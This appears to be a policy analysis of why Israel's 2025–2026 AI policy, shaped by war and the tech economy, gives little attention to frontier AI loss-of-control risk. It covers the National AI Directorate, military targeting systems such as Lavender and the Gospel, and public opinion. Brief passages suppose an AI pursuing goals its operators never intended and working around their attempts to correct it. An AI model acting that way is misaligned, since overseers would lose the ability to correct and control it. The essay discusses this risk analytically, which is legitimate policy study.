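In their critique, Sobelman and Genkin object to waste and the pursuit of prestige, although the subtitle, *Rushing Toward the AI Abyss*, sounds like a warning about dangerous technology. They make no argument about safety and do not discuss loss of control, the testing of frontier AI or the possibility that faster development might be harmful in itself. They want Israel to stop fixating on competition because rankings are a poor guide to spending, and they agree that AI could contribute to Israel's qualitative edge.

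Their earlier INSS paper, *The Artificial Intelligence Challenge* (2025), had also helped to raise the alarm about decline. It appeared on the day of the Knesset debate and called for an urgent new strategy. As they acknowledged in their later critique, it also recommended a supercomputer with at least 40,000 processors. Press criticism of the Nagel report was also about money. Calcalist complained that the report lacked footnotes and any cost-benefit analysis. The argument over the largest AI plan in Israel's history was therefore about how to speed up, and the most detailed objections did not challenge the assumption that Israel should do so.

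### From the committee to the Directorate

On 21 September 2025 the government adopted the committee's central recommendations and created the National AI Directorate. Port2Port's *National AI Hub Launched by Israeli Government* reported that ministers would approve a multi-year plan within 120 days. That deadline fell in January 2026, during the quiet months after the second Gaza ceasefire, and the government missed it by about five months. The Iran war began after the deadline had passed, so it can explain only part of the delay.

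Erez Askal, the Directorate's head, is a reserve brigadier general who once commanded Unit 9900, which produces intelligence from satellite and aerial images. In early June 2026 he told a conference that Israel had entered a "global AI club" that was increasingly closing its doors, according to JNS's *Israel aims to lead next phase of AI revolution, PMO official says*, which misnamed him Eshel. He said that while the great powers fought an arms race over chips, energy and models, Israel's advantage lay in applying AI to real problems. On this view Israel mainly uses other countries' most advanced models, which may make managing the risks of frontier AI seem like those countries' responsibility.

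The national programme that ministers approved on 16 June nevertheless seeks those foundations too. It sets a goal of 100,000 processors and promises a national quantum computer, training at every level of education, and a plan for workers whose jobs AI will change. Askal told Israel National News that the coming years would show which countries led and which would have to rely on technology "developed by others". At the official launch in August, Netanyahu spoke of a "historic window of opportunity" that would be very short (Israel National News, *Netanyahu launches national AI program*, 2026), a belief that leaves little patience for anything that causes delay.

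The plan's details were more modest than the speeches. Globes' *Israel AI Directorate unveils modest national plan* reported that it included 30 hours a year of AI lessons for two school grades and a scheme to bring home 100 scientists, three of whom had agreed to come. The newspaper priced the newest processors at $135,000 each, so 100,000 of them would cost $13.5 billion. Officials were reportedly willing to settle for adding 3,000 to 6,000 for government and universities and encouraging private companies to buy the rest. The electricity regulator had suspended new connections for data centres. Although the programme's stated aim was technological independence, the government was planning to put its supercomputer abroad because building there would be faster.

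Even so, the state was spending more on AI. Globes put the Directorate's 2026 budget at NIS 3 billion, after the Finance Ministry had trimmed a planned increase. The previous national programme had about NIS 1 billion for 2021 to 2027. This growth would be hard to explain if war had simply used up the state's capacity for AI policy. But the state may not spend all the money it approves. The State Comptroller found that by the end of 2023 it had committed only 40% of the money for the first phase of the earlier programme. The Directorate has not published a breakdown of its budget, which could include a small sum for work on AI's dangers.

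Israel is short of both staff and specialists for this work. The Directorate has about 20 staff, and the Nagel Committee counted only 120 researchers in core AI disciplines in Israel. Testing frontier AI requires the same specialists as building it. But Israeli committees have complained about the shortage since before the war, and the Directorate plans to place the specialists it hopes to attract in research and industry.

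### Washington closes the door

Recent US decisions have given Israelis reason to fear losing access to AI. In January 2025 the outgoing Biden administration set new limits on exports of advanced processors that, unlike earlier ones, applied to Israel. On 12 June 2026 the Trump administration, citing national security, ordered Anthropic to cut off foreign users from its two most advanced models, Mythos 5 and Fable 5. Lorber (2026) reported in *The Battle over Access to Artificial Intelligence*, an INSS paper, that the order covered even Anthropic's foreign employees.

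Hadas Lorber described the problem as one of "access sovereignty", a country's ability to keep using the world's best AI without interruption. Israel's defence industries and start-ups increasingly rely on American models to write software and do research, so a cut-off would slow both. Lorber considered full independence neither realistic nor desirable. She recommended securing long-term access through talks with Washington and the leading AI companies. She also proposed more computing power at home, specialised Israeli models and a permanent government body to track the country's dependence on foreign technology.

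American officials were worried partly about what such models could do in cyberattacks and weapons development. Lorber acknowledged this, but the lesson she drew for Israel was about keeping its access to the models. She could also have concluded that Israel should be able to test any model dangerous enough for Washington to withhold. Her proposals leave some room for that, since she suggested offering the Americans "trust, security and control" mechanisms in return for continued access. An Israeli body that could evaluate and protect powerful models would be useful in such a deal, even to officials who gave no thought to human extinction.

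The order came four days before ministers approved the national programme, too late to have shaped it much, but it probably influenced what followed. By August the Directorate was inviting proposals for an Israeli language model, and Globes reported that one purpose was to prepare in case foreign companies denied Israeli institutions access.

### Two ways of losing control

Askal spoke mainly about the fear of dependence when he opened a conference at Tel Aviv University on 9 November 2026. He said AI would soon run electricity, water, healthcare and other services. According to The Jerusalem Post's *Israel faces sovereignty threat from foreign AI control, AI chief warns*, he said countries without a plan for this would lose large parts of their sovereignty to foreign companies within five to seven years. He warned that in a geopolitical crisis, Israel might find it no longer controlled these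 services. He said of AI that "whoever controls it will control the switch of states", as translated in i24NEWS's *Israel’s AI chief* (2026).

This warning about losing control of essential systems because of AI came from the official in charge of AI policy, two months after the autumn's warnings from inside the AI companies, but it concerns a different danger. If a foreign company's AI managed Israel's water supply, the company might switch it off because its government demanded it. That is the case Askal described, and Israel could protect itself with its own model, a local data centre or a second supplier. The AI might also pursue its targets in ways its operators never intended and work around their attempts to correct it, and an Israeli model on Israeli processors could do the same. Askal's metaphor is about who controls the switch and assumes that it works, whereas people who fear loss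 of control think it may not work for anyone.

The two debates can use the same words to mean different things. AI researchers call a system "misaligned" if its goals differ from those of the people it serves. An article in The Jerusalem Post arguing for a national language model applied the word to the interests of foreigners, warning that without such a model, Israeli education might come to rest on "foreign information and misaligned interests".

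Some precautions would help against both dangers. Engineers who can still run the waterworks by hand are useful whether a foreign company or the AI itself caused the failure. Owning the hardware also makes it easier to inspect a model and shut it down. But other measures that address one danger may conflict with those that address the other. Askal took it for granted that AI would run essential services and wanted Israel to build its own systems quickly. A government that achieved all of this could still be badly exposed to loss of control. Someone worried about that danger would first ask which services AI should run at all, and might prefer a slower start.

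According to Arutz Sheva's Hebrew report on the speech, he also called for AI that people can trust, clear responsibility for systems' behavior and results, and protection against attack and misuse. He wanted flexible regulation and a public debate about values. A ministry could build serious safety work on those principles. As reported, though, they came with no test, budget or timetable, while the infrastructure plans specified two gigawatts of power and 100,000 processors.

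### Is anyone working on frontier AI risk?

On the day of the speech, the Directorate launched a National Institute for Impact-Oriented AI. The institute's job is to get AI into use, not to test advanced models and study their risks as an AI safety institute would. It will work on nine national challenges, including health, ageing, education and climate. Askal's examples were fourth-grade mathematics, traffic jams on Highway 6 and a patient's first meeting with a doctor. The institute plans 10 to 14 projects a year and aims to have five of the first ten in use within a year.

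The Israel Innovation Authority's *National Program for Artificial Intelligence* (2025), published before the Nagel report, includes "safe" and "responsible and trustworthy" AI among its aims, in the context of public services, citizens' rights and workforce skills. Its objective for Israel's place in the world cites technological sovereignty, the qualitative edge and "freedom of action". Israel would take part in international talks on AI rules partly to preserve that freedom.

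The Directorate came closest to frontier AI testing in Washington in June 2026, when Askal presented a two-part mission of making AI models safe to use and using AI to defend computer networks. FDD's *Israel’s New AI Directorate Is an Opening for the U.S* (2026) connected this with the new American system that gives officials 30 days to review a model before its release. Leah Siskind, who wrote the brief, argued that reviewers need to know what makes a model dangerous and that Israelis could help them find out.

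The dangers Siskind listed all come from human enemies who manipulate or poison models, or turn them against the networks they protect. But a team that can detect whether someone has secretly altered a model's behaviour is also better placed to notice when training has produced behaviour nobody wanted. Siskind proposed helping American reviewers, and there is no reported commitment from Askal to do so. Nagel is also a senior fellow at Siskind's institute, a Washington think tank that favours closer cooperation with Israel.

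Outside government, Israelis have taken part in international work on AI risk. Amit Ashkenazi contributed to the 2026 International AI Safety Report on behalf of the Shamgar Center, a digital law centre at Tel Aviv University, according to the centre's notice *The 2026 International AI Safety Report* (2026). The notice appeared in early February, a few weeks before the Iran war. Ashkenazi stressed the need to strengthen traditional regulators as well as new AI bodies, so that each could deal with the risks in its own sector. That is sensible advice for medicine or banking, and it matches the policy Israel already had. It helps less with a model that could cause harm in every sector at once, because no health or banking regulator is equipped to test one.

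In *Safeguarding in the Age of Artificial Intelligence*, a book from the Israel Democracy Institute, Shwartz Altshuler and Sierra deliberately start from human vulnerability instead of concentrating on "abstract existential risks". They sort harms into physical, emotional, cognitive, financial and social ones, and look especially at children, Arab citizens, the ultra-Orthodox and older people. They chose this approach because they think debates about alignment and safety often overlook what happens to people who use AI every day, and because they wanted to avoid both techno-optimism and "catastrophic speculation".

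This is good evidence about why an informed Israeli might give existential risk little space. Tehilla Shwartz Altshuler knows the case for taking it seriously, and wrote in September 2026 about the alarm at the top of the AI industry. Neither she nor Michael Sierra cites the war as a reason when describing the book. They give the same reasons as critics of existential warnings in peaceful countries. One of their concerns is close to loss of control, which is that people who rely on AI for reasoning will gradually lose the ability to judge for themselves. Such people would also be poor at noticing when a system was going wrong.

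None of these initiatives is an AI safety institute, and public accounts of the Directorate's work describe no programme for testing whether frontier models might escape human control. But the 2025 programme expressly leaves defence to other bodies, and military or intelligence units could be testing advanced models in secret. If so, their work has not visibly influenced the public plans.

### An older idea in wartime language

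The view that Israel's danger lies in falling behind predates the war. The top-five goal and the link to national security date from 2018, and the first plan's published title already referred to "Strengthening National Security and Scientific-Technological Resilience". In February 2023, the same government that would later go to war passed a resolution on *Reinforcement of the technological leadership of the State of Israel* (2023). Retired officers were also involved before the war. Isaac Ben-Israel, a reserve major general, led the 2018 effort with Eviatar Matania.

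The tone of AI policy and the people in charge of it changed during the war. For several years civilian research and innovation bodies had largely run the policy. In 2025 it moved to the Prime Minister's Office, first under Nagel and then under Askal, whose initial staff came from the Defence Ministry, the Prime Minister's Office and the Finance Ministry. The language shifted from resilience to sovereignty and necessity. *Preparing Israel for a revolution in AI leadership*, a Jerusalem Post opinion article of September 2026, called control of AI infrastructure "perhaps even existential". The war may well have made such language more natural, and a country that depends on foreign weapons in wartime has good reason to fear foreign control of anything else it needs.

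But the war coincided with a worldwide investment race set off by ChatGPT, and with American restrictions that showed even allies could lose access. Sobelman and Genkin note that "sovereign compute" has also gained ground in Europe and parts of Asia, including in countries that are not at war. The move to the Prime Minister's Office also had a bureaucratic cause. Globes reported that the forum previously responsible for AI had fallen out with Netanyahu and with Finance Ministry officials.

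Security reframing fits this history better than crowding out does. Ministers kept raising AI throughout the war, and each time they treated having too little of it as the threat. The war probably strengthened that habit, though nobody has measured by how much. The war did not force ministers to leave out safety, since a state that expects its enemies to attack the AI running its power stations has an unusually strong reason to find out how that AI can fail.

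## Military AI and the wartime debate about it

The Israeli army has used AI to help find people and buildings to bomb in Gaza. The dispute over those systems could have made Israelis more alert to the danger of losing control of AI. But it could also have made them less alert, because military AI can look like protection, criticism of it can sound like criticism of the army in wartime, and critics may focus on civilian deaths and human review of targets rather than the technology's future.

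### What Lavender and the Gospel do

The Gospel, or Habsora in Hebrew, combines large data sets and suggests buildings and other objects that an armed group may be using. The Israeli army says it first used the system in an operation in 2021 (IDF 2024). *Israel's Targeting AI*, published by the British defence think tank RUSI, describes a directorate of hundreds of soldiers and analysts that builds a "bank" of targets before a war so that the army does not run short. According to the NZ Herald, the bank ran low after 7 October 2023, and the army turned to the Gospel, which could quickly generate hundreds more targets.

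In April 2024, the Israeli journalist Yuval Abraham revealed how the AI system Lavender identified people as potential targets. His report, published in +972 Magazine and its Hebrew sister publication Local Call, drew on unnamed intelligence officers. *Israel's reported use of AI in its Gaza war* (Meyer, 2024) summarises their account, in which developers trained Lavender on photographs, phone data, communication patterns and social media links to recognise what known militants had in common. The system then gave almost everyone in Gaza a score from 1 to 100, and people with high scores became potential targets, as many as 37,000 at one point. The training data included some civil defence workers, which could have taught the system to mistake rescuers for militants.

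The officers said the army knew that Lavender was right only about 90% of the time and had accepted 15 or 20 civilian deaths to kill one junior militant. The Conversation reported that another system, called Where's Daddy?, alerted the army when a marked man returned home, often to his family. In the extract in Longreads (2024), one officer described people as a "rubber stamp" and said he normally spent about 20 seconds on each target, only to check that it was a man.

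At that speed, one person could check 37,000 names in about 206 hours, or roughly five working weeks. If a tenth of the names were wrong, about 3,700 people on the list were not militants. These figures are a rough guide to how thin the checking may have been, but they don't measure how many people the army killed by mistake, because it did not necessarily attack everyone listed.

The army calls the press reports false. It describes Lavender as a database for cross-referencing intelligence, not a list of people to attack. The army's rules require a trained analyst to identify each target, an authorised intelligence officer to approve it, and a commander to decide on the strike after weighing the expected harm to civilians. Neither tool may be the sole basis for choosing a target, however accurate it is.

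These accounts conflict less than they seem to, because Abraham's sources described what officers did early in the war, while the army mostly explains what its procedures require. An officer who approved a name after 20 seconds would have met the rule that a human must decide, but not the requirement to examine the underlying intelligence. In *Gaza: Israeli Military's Digital Tools Risk Civilian Harm* (2024), Human Rights Watch concluded that four of the army's digital tools relied on faulty data and inexact approximations, but acknowledged that it could not document when, where or how much the army used them.

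On both accounts, people stayed in control of Lavender. If officers approved strikes too quickly, their commanders had allowed it and could have slowed the process or stopped using the tool. Meyer made the same point when he wrote that letting machines make life-or-death decisions "is a human decision". But someone who approves nearly everything a machine proposes is a poor safeguard against its errors, including those of an AI pursuing its own goals.

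### A documentary and a second war

The most detailed testimony since 2024 comes from *NAZA*, a documentary by Abraham and Rachel Szor that premiered in Venice on 10 September 2026. The title is the army's Hebrew abbreviation for collateral damage. Abraham and Szor (2026) wrote in *‘NAZA’* that they had interviewed 24 Israeli soldiers over three years, most of them intelligence officers. One soldier described hundreds of cases in which he knew a family was at home, talking or watching television, and cleared the strike anyway. Abraham and Szor concluded that the army had killed civilians deliberately, as a matter of policy.

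Much of this was already public. In *‘NAZA’ is a blistering indictment of Israel’s deep moral rot*, Reiff (2026) told +972's readers that they would recognise much of the content, though the film gave more detail about the systems than ever before. The army "categorically" rejected the accusations, questioned the reliability of the anonymous witnesses (The Straits Times, *Netanyahu demands probe into sources of award-winning Gaza film*, 2026) and issued a ten-page response (Mottram, *NAZA review*, 2026).

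Critics now emphasise the scale of the bombing more than individual errors. Ben Daniel (2026), in *Israel’s leaders vowed to wipe out Gaza. AI made it possible*, noted that the army reported hitting 15,000 targets in the first 35 days, more than twice as many as in the whole 51-day war of 2014 and roughly three times the daily rate. AI was only one reason for the increase, because the government also wanted more bombing. Ben Daniel cites an Israeli newspaper's report that, at a cabinet meeting two days into the war, Netanyahu was told the air force had struck 1,500 targets and asked why it had not struck 5,000.

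Reporting on AI in the Iran war of 2026 mainly covers the American side. *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI* (O'Connor, 2026) reports that the United States and Israel struck more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours and 13,000 within a month, with the help of an American system called Maven. Former officials told O'Connor that such systems had largely worked as programmed, but that the people using them might be unable to keep up. The Washington Institute's *AI Accelerated U.S. Operations in Iran* similarly argues that analysts must know when to question a machine's recommendations.

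If AI works as programmed in a war but too fast for its users to oversee properly, this supports one part of the worry about loss of control, which is that people can gradually give up meaningful oversight without any machine resisting them. The same war could also persuade people that AI is effective and follows instructions, and that the only thing to worry about is who gives them.

### AI as protection

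The army presents its AI tools as a way of protecting civilians. It told The Washington Post that "if anything, these tools have minimized collateral damage", which The Jerusalem Post reported to Israeli readers. All Israel News' *Israel's use of AI on the battlefield* was based on a report by the Israeli broadcaster Kan, which drew on a New York Times investigation, and had a subheading about AI-driven precision that helps reduce civilian casualties.

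Ben Daniel objects that the number of unintended victims grew as Israeli bombs became more precise, because precision became a reason to use force more often. A system that made each strike safer for bystanders could still cause more deaths if it led to many more strikes.

Presenting military AI as protection can change opinion. *Perceptions of AI Across Sectors* (2025), a review of research on public attitudes, includes a 2015 experiment on Americans' support for autonomous weapons. Support was 61% when the researchers presented the weapons as protecting American soldiers and as more effective than the alternatives, and 41% when they presented them as offensive and no more effective. Because the descriptions also differed on effectiveness, protection may account for only part of the 20-point difference. The experiment also measured support for the weapons rather than worry about AI.

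There appears to be no published Israeli poll on military AI. *Beyond Killer Robots* (2026) uses a January 2026 survey of 9,000 people in nine countries, not including Israel, about uses of military AI ranging from decision support to fully autonomous lethal force. One explanation it tests is that people judge military AI by their general opinion of AI. If that holds in Israel, Israelis would accept military AI because they already like AI, and their enthusiasm for AI would not come from the army's tools.

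Israeli polls about the army are the nearest substitute for polls about its AI. In a wartime survey by the Accord Center, an Israeli research group, 59% of Israelis and 69% of Jewish Israelis said the army was making efforts to avoid harming civilians, i24NEWS reported. People who believe this are more likely to accept the army's claim that its AI saves lives. But they may trust the army's commanders or lawyers and have no opinion about its AI.

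The idea that Israelis see AI as protection could help explain their high hopes for the technology, but Gillespie and colleagues found them about as worried about it as people elsewhere. Someone can be grateful for a system that finds rocket launchers and still fear what a more capable one might do.

### Criticism of AI and loyalty to the army

The reaction to the documentary *NAZA* shows how risky it is to criticise the army's use of AI. According to Ben Daniel's *Why ‘NAZA’ terrifies Israel's liberal elite* (2026), the chief of staff called the film a "blood libel", and Netanyahu and the culture minister backed a plan to strip its directors of their citizenship. Al-Monitor's *Gaza documentary sparks political storm in Israel* (2026) described a graffiti artist's mural of the directors' faces with the word "traitors" and red targets beside them, and called criticism of the army's conduct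 in Gaza taboo.

On 11 October, Netanyahu asked the state attorney and the heads of the army and the domestic security service to investigate and prosecute the film's participants. The Jerusalem Post's *Benjamin Netanyahu demands investigation into 'NAZA' documentary participants* listed the grounds as security offences, criminal defamation and harm to Israel's diplomatic and security interests. Other Israelis responded with their own film, which The Jerusalem Post's *Israeli filmmakers launch counter-documentary to rebut ‘NAZA’* described as an attempt to intercept the global narrative. Its makers claimed more than 22 million views in under a week, the Russian-language site NEWSru.co.il reported.

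Hardly any of this anger was about AI. *NAZA may be propaganda, but Israeli leaders helped sell its genocide narrative* (Yemini, 2026), published in Ynetnews, questioned the anonymous testimony and the accusation of genocide, but also blamed Israeli leaders whose inflammatory remarks had made the accusation easier to believe. A commentator on the Israeli news site Walla found the testimony disturbing but criticised the directors for leaving out basic details and failing to address the army's version. Both pieces are about journalism, reputation and the conduct of the war. *NAZA exposes Israel’s crisis of credibility over Gaza* (Perry, 2026), published in the American Jewish newspaper The Forward, put more weight on the technology, arguing that the film had reopened questions about AI-enabled decisions to strike.

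Israelis could also discuss the dangers of AI without accusing any soldier of wrongdoing. The Israeli press did so that same autumn, when it debated the warnings from inside the AI companies, and none of the articles described earlier mentions anyone calling those writers disloyal. Wartime loyalty therefore helps explain why Israelis rarely criticise Lavender, but not why they say little about loss of control.

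Intelligence officers who worked with military AI systems are among the Israelis best placed to describe how human oversight of AI breaks down. The soldiers in the film *NAZA* insisted on anonymity because they feared retaliation, and Netanyahu's request for prosecutions gives others a reason to stay silent. Jacob Coxon, by contrast, could leave Anthropic and publish a warning under his own name. Israel may be missing similar testimony from insiders, though the soldiers in the film were not warning about AI escaping control, and nobody knows whether others would.

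There is little evidence of how the Israeli media treated Lavender before the film. Ben Daniel writes that the central revelations were not new, and that Israeli journalists had years to pursue them after Abraham's first report on AI targeting in November 2023. He sees the uproar as a reaction to facts that Israelis had tolerated while only marginal outlets reported them. He writes for the magazine that broke the story, so he has an interest in this reading, and he gives no count of articles. If he is right, a lack of attention did hold back the debate about military AI, but reluctance to examine the army is as likely a cause of that inattention as a shortage of space in wartime news.

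### Civilian deaths and the 20-second check

Critics of Lavender and the Gospel mostly ask whom the army killed and how carefully anyone checked the targets. Human Rights Watch focused on the data and the laws of war. RUSI's *The Israel Defense Forces' Use of AI in Gaza* adds that some mistakes are inevitable in such a system, and that there was no sign of a process for correcting Lavender while it was in use. Researchers can investigate these questions without a theory of what future AI might do, because they concern harm that has already happened.

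This focus might draw attention away from the risk of losing control of AI. Abraham told Democracy Now! that such systems are "a danger to humanity", which resembles an existential warning, but the reason he gave was that AI-based warfare lets people escape accountability. A ban on careless targeting would address the threat of commanders blaming a machine, but it would not make frontier AI safer.

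Some writers have tried to bring the two debates together. After the 2024 AI safety summit in Seoul, Megivern, a fellow at the American think tank Defense Priorities, complained that leaders had discussed safety and safety institutes without addressing military uses. She gave Lavender as an example of what could go wrong. In her view, Israel's targeting systems are part of the AI safety agenda, not a distraction from it. Hoes and Gilardi's experiments suggest that concern about one danger of AI need not reduce concern about another.

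Israel also had few such critics to distract. In the Accord Center's survey, 62% of Israelis and 76% of Jews agreed that there are no innocent people in Gaza. Attitudes had begun to harden before the war. In an Israel Democracy Institute poll reported by the Jerusalem Post, 45.5% supported targeting civilians in Gaza to deter rocket fire, up from 27.5% in 2018, while the share who wanted military operations to comply with international law fell from 80% to 63%. Most Israelis were not focusing their concern about AI on Palestinian deaths. The focus on civilian harm probably influences foreign critics and a small Israeli minority more.

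The question of human review could have led Israelis to think about loss of control. Antebi made the connection in 2021 in *Artificial Intelligence and National Security in Israel*, written for INSS, where she warned that AI might speed up fighting beyond its operators' ability to understand and control events. Systems could produce unexpected results because their assumptions differed from a person's, and two rival systems trained on different data could interact dangerously. She also described the dilemma behind the 20-second check, which is that keeping a person in the process slows it down and an enemy may choose not to keep one.

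Antebi worried that a battle could move too fast for people to manage, not that an AI would resist being switched off. Still, her analysis would have given Israelis who took it seriously a local, practical reason to study how people lose control of AI. The later dispute over Lavender made her warnings about speed look more urgent, but it came to be about the army's morality.

### Israel's position at the United Nations

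In 2025 Israel set out its view of military AI in a submission to the UN secretary-general. The General Assembly had asked states for their views in a resolution of 24 December 2024, which Israel supported. Israel wrote that AI may help armies comply with the laws of war and that, because of such opportunities, the technologies "should not be negatively stigmatized".

The reasoning is weak as an answer to critics. A technology's possible benefits are a reason not to ban it outright, but they do not show whether a particular army has used it well. The wording also treats a bad reputation as a problem in itself, but a government worried about its own systems might welcome some suspicion, because suspicious officers check more carefully.

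The rest of the submission is more cautious. Israel accepted that states should explore risks as well as benefits. It listed principles it called basic and commonly shared, including compliance with international law, legal reviews, oversight by senior officials of uses with serious consequences, and "a responsible chain of human command and control". An army that applied these principles strictly would not let an officer approve a target after only a brief look.

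All these principles concern the conduct of people. Israel named no specific risk and did not discuss AI that behaves in ways its operators never intended. Its list also leaves out the call to "minimize unintended bias and accidents", which Meyer quoted from the American-led declaration on military AI that Israel had recently endorsed. The omission may mean little, since Israel was giving examples and had endorsed the full text.

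Israel became more willing to make formal commitments on military AI during the war. In December 2023 it abstained on a General Assembly resolution that expressed concern about autonomous weapons, and in April 2024 it had still not joined the American-led declaration. By 2025 it had joined the declaration and voted for the new resolution. These commitments are not binding and may have served partly to answer accusations about Gaza. Still, Israel's diplomats found time during the war to consider rules for AI, and they presented it mainly as a technology whose benefits could be lost to suspicion.

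### Is military AI part of national identity?

A broader argument is that military AI has become part of how Israelis see their country, so fearing AI feels like doubting Israel. This argument draws on the "start-up nation" story, in which Israel's technology industry grew partly from the skills and contacts young people gain in the army. That link is real. Between 2003 and 2010, about a hundred veterans of Unit 81, a secret technology unit, founded some fifty companies.

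Ben Daniel argues that *NAZA* caused such fury because it accused the Israeli elite. He calls Unit 8200, the army's large signals-intelligence unit, that elite's "Holy of Holies". Its soldiers come from top schools and go on to universities and technology companies, and liberal Israelis identify with them. Abraham and Szor also wrote that most of their witnesses belonged to the socioeconomic elite and that some were proud of their professional accomplishments.

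If Ben Daniel is right, Israelis are proud of the army's people and units rather than its AI, which benefits by association. Polls find a strong attachment to the army, though the results cited here don't measure attitudes toward AI. In a wartime survey by the Israel Democracy Institute, 68.5% of Jewish Israelis trusted the chief of staff, compared with 46% who trusted the prime minister. The Jerusalem Post reported that support among Jews for replacing conscription with an all-volunteer army fell from 47% in 2022 to 27% after the war began.

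There is better evidence that AI itself was not central to national identity before the war. In 2021 Antebi found that decision-makers tended not to know what AI could do and that commanders were reluctant to act on its analyses. Security bodies preferred to spend money on cyber technology, and some had no AI budget. Enthusiasm seems to have been strongest in intelligence, where the head of a key unit wrote a pseudonymous book, *The Human–Machine Team*, setting out a vision of AI-powered warfare.

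The army's public statements don't suggest much pride in AI either. It has called Lavender and the Gospel "merely tools", compared them with data processing that armies use worldwide, and insisted that Lavender is a database. Legal caution explains some of this, since boasting about AI that selects targets would help those who accuse Israel of war crimes. But if the army saw AI as central to its identity, it would probably find it harder to describe its most famous AI system as a database.

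Survey results also fit the claim poorly. If fearing AI felt disloyal, Israelis should have been less willing than other people to admit worrying about it, but between 2022 and 2024 they were not. The wide gap between Jews and Arabs in JPPI's survey fits the claim a little better, since the army is a mainly Jewish institution, but distrust of the authorities could also explain it. Pride in military technology may make Israelis more receptive to AI, though no study has separated its effect from that of pride in the army or the appeal of well-paid technology jobs.

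### Did 7 October make Israelis trust automation less?

The Hamas attack gave Israelis a reason to distrust automated defence. Cameras, sensors and remote-controlled guns guarded the border with Gaza, but the attackers disabled many and broke through. Two years earlier, Antebi had described one weakness of relying on such technology. She wrote that security agencies collected most of their data in routine times, so AI systems would learn from quiet periods and past emergencies, which was like preparing for a war that had already happened.

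If Israelis had drawn this lesson about technology in general, they should also have become more worried about AI, but the army, at least, seems to have become more willing to rely on it. Within weeks the army was using the Gospel to find new targets, and by Abraham's account it gave officers sweeping approval to adopt Lavender's lists without examining why the system had selected a name. The commanders Antebi described in 2021 had been reluctant to rely on AI. Urgency may explain the change better than trust, because an officer who needs thousands of targets may use a tool despite doubting it.

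There is no clear sign of new distrust in public opinion either. Israelis' worry about AI grew no faster than other people's after the 7 October attack, and their enthusiasm was still unusually high in early 2025. The attack may have increased distrust of AI while the war drew attention away from other worries about it, so that the two effects cancelled out. But the averages would look the same if neither effect existed, which is the simpler explanation.

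The attack may not have damaged AI's reputation partly because people had made the most memorable mistakes. Shortly before the attack, a sergeant in Unit 8200 warned senior intelligence officers by email that Hamas's invasion plan was "no longer a plan only on paper". A lieutenant colonel replied to the sergeant's warnings, "It sounds imaginary to me." A study by IDA, an American defence research institute, opens with both quotations. Someone who knows this story could conclude that Israel needed officers who listened, or even machines that would not dismiss a warning because it seemed far-fetched.

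Blame in political debate has also fallen on people rather than technology. The Jerusalem Post's *‘NAZA’ isn’t the problem. Israeli society is*, an opinion article from the election campaign, attacked voters who would re-elect the leaders who had failed on 7 October. An opposition trying to remove a prime minister has little reason to blame failed sensors.

The new support for conscription may reflect a more limited distrust of technology. Some Israelis may have decided that it cannot replace soldiers on a border, and so turned against a smaller, professional army. But the poll question was about conscription rather than technology, and a long war on several fronts is reason enough to want more soldiers.

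A University of Haifa study could provide more direct evidence about the army. In *The Use of Military AI Tools vs. “Traditional” Decision-Making in Targeting Processes*, Shereshevky, Gross and Shandler describe an experiment in which military personnel judge intelligence about a target that comes from either AI or human analysts. If participants accept intelligence from AI more readily, 7 October did not make them wary of automation, and the army's rule that a human must decide is a weaker safeguard than it sounds.

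## The weight of the technology sector

Economic interest, rather than war, could explain why concern about losing control of AI is low in Israel. This explanation rests on how much the country earns from technology. It works only if people who profit from technology worry less about AI, or if officials who depend on revenue from the sector avoid the subject.

### Output, exports, jobs and tax

Most of the latest official shares come from *The State of High Tech 2026* (2026), an annual report by the Israel Innovation Authority, the state agency that funds technology companies. The income tax share is older and comes from tax records that the agency analysed with the Finance Ministry for *High-Tech Sector's Contribution to State Revenues from Individuals and Companies*.

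| Measure | High-tech's share | Year | What it counts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Output | 18.3% of GDP | 2025 | Includes start-ups, but not telecommunications or public research |
| Exports | 58% | 2025 | Goods and services, without start-ups, trading firms or diamond processing |
| Employment | 11.4% | 2025 | Employees aged 25 to 64 |
| Income tax | 36% of tax on salaries | 2021 | Tax paid by high-tech employees, not by companies |

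None of these figures measures AI alone, because "high-tech" covers medicines and aircraft as well as software and electronics. The output share may also change, since the statistics bureau revises its estimates for up to four years.

High-tech's share of employment depends heavily on which workers are included. The Aaron Institute, a research centre at Reichman University, counted 424,000 high-tech employees in early 2026, or 12% of the total. Adding computer staff in banks and other industries raised the share to 17%, according to Ynetnews' *Defense and chip hiring push Israeli tech employment to new record* (2026).

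The tax share is so large because high-tech workers earned 2.7 times the average wage in 2021 and Israel taxes high incomes at higher rates. They paid an average of NIS 6,966 a month in income tax, compared with NIS 1,112 in the rest of the economy. On a narrower definition reported by CTech, 7.7% of workers paid about 35% of the tax on wages.

Employees account for 85% of the state's revenue from the sector, because start-ups rarely make taxable profits and most of the profitable companies enjoy tax breaks. The state therefore depends on keeping well-paid jobs in Israel, and those jobs can move abroad. Private Israeli technology companies had 62% of their staff in Israel in March 2026, down from 69% in early 2019. The number of high-tech workers leaving for long periods rose by 42% in the summer of 2023, after the government announced its judicial overhaul, and by another 14% the following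 summer, during the war. A government that fears losing these jobs and workers has a reason to avoid AI rules stricter than those in other countries, and this was already true before October 2023.

### Where defence and business meet

Israeli defence companies signed export contracts worth $19.2 billion in 2025, 47% more than the $13.1 billion of 2023, according to the Israel Ministry of Defense's *Israel Defense Exports Update* (2026). The ministry counts contracts that companies report signing, not deliveries, so the figure is not a share of the year's exports. The growth began before the war, with contracts more than doubling between 2015 and 2022.

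The Jerusalem Post (2026) reported that defence start-ups working with the Defence Ministry raised nearly $3 billion from investors in the first half of 2026, three times as much as in all of 2025. It also reported that defence companies and those selling to both military and civilian customers received almost 30% of the $8.4 billion invested privately in Israeli technology. That is about $2.5 billion, less than the first figure, so the two must be based on different definitions. The start-ups' orders are still small by comparison, at NIS 1.08 billion in 2025, about a quarter of them from abroad, according to Globes' *Defense Ministry orders boost Israeli startups* (2026).

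These sums include much that is unrelated to AI, but they give more Israelis a financial interest in military technology at a time when AI threatens civilian software jobs. Ynetnews reported that employment in the part of high-tech that includes defence and chip companies rose by 15.4% in the first quarter of 2026. Many technology companies also announced layoffs that they attributed partly to AI, but most of those came in the second quarter. An engineer who moves from a software company to a maker of autonomous drones has both a financial and a patriotic reason to want the technology to succeed.

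This makes the economic explanation harder to separate from the war, which has increased demand for what these companies sell. The war would still be giving people a reason to favour AI rather than crowding out concern about its risks.

### The Innovation Authority's strategy

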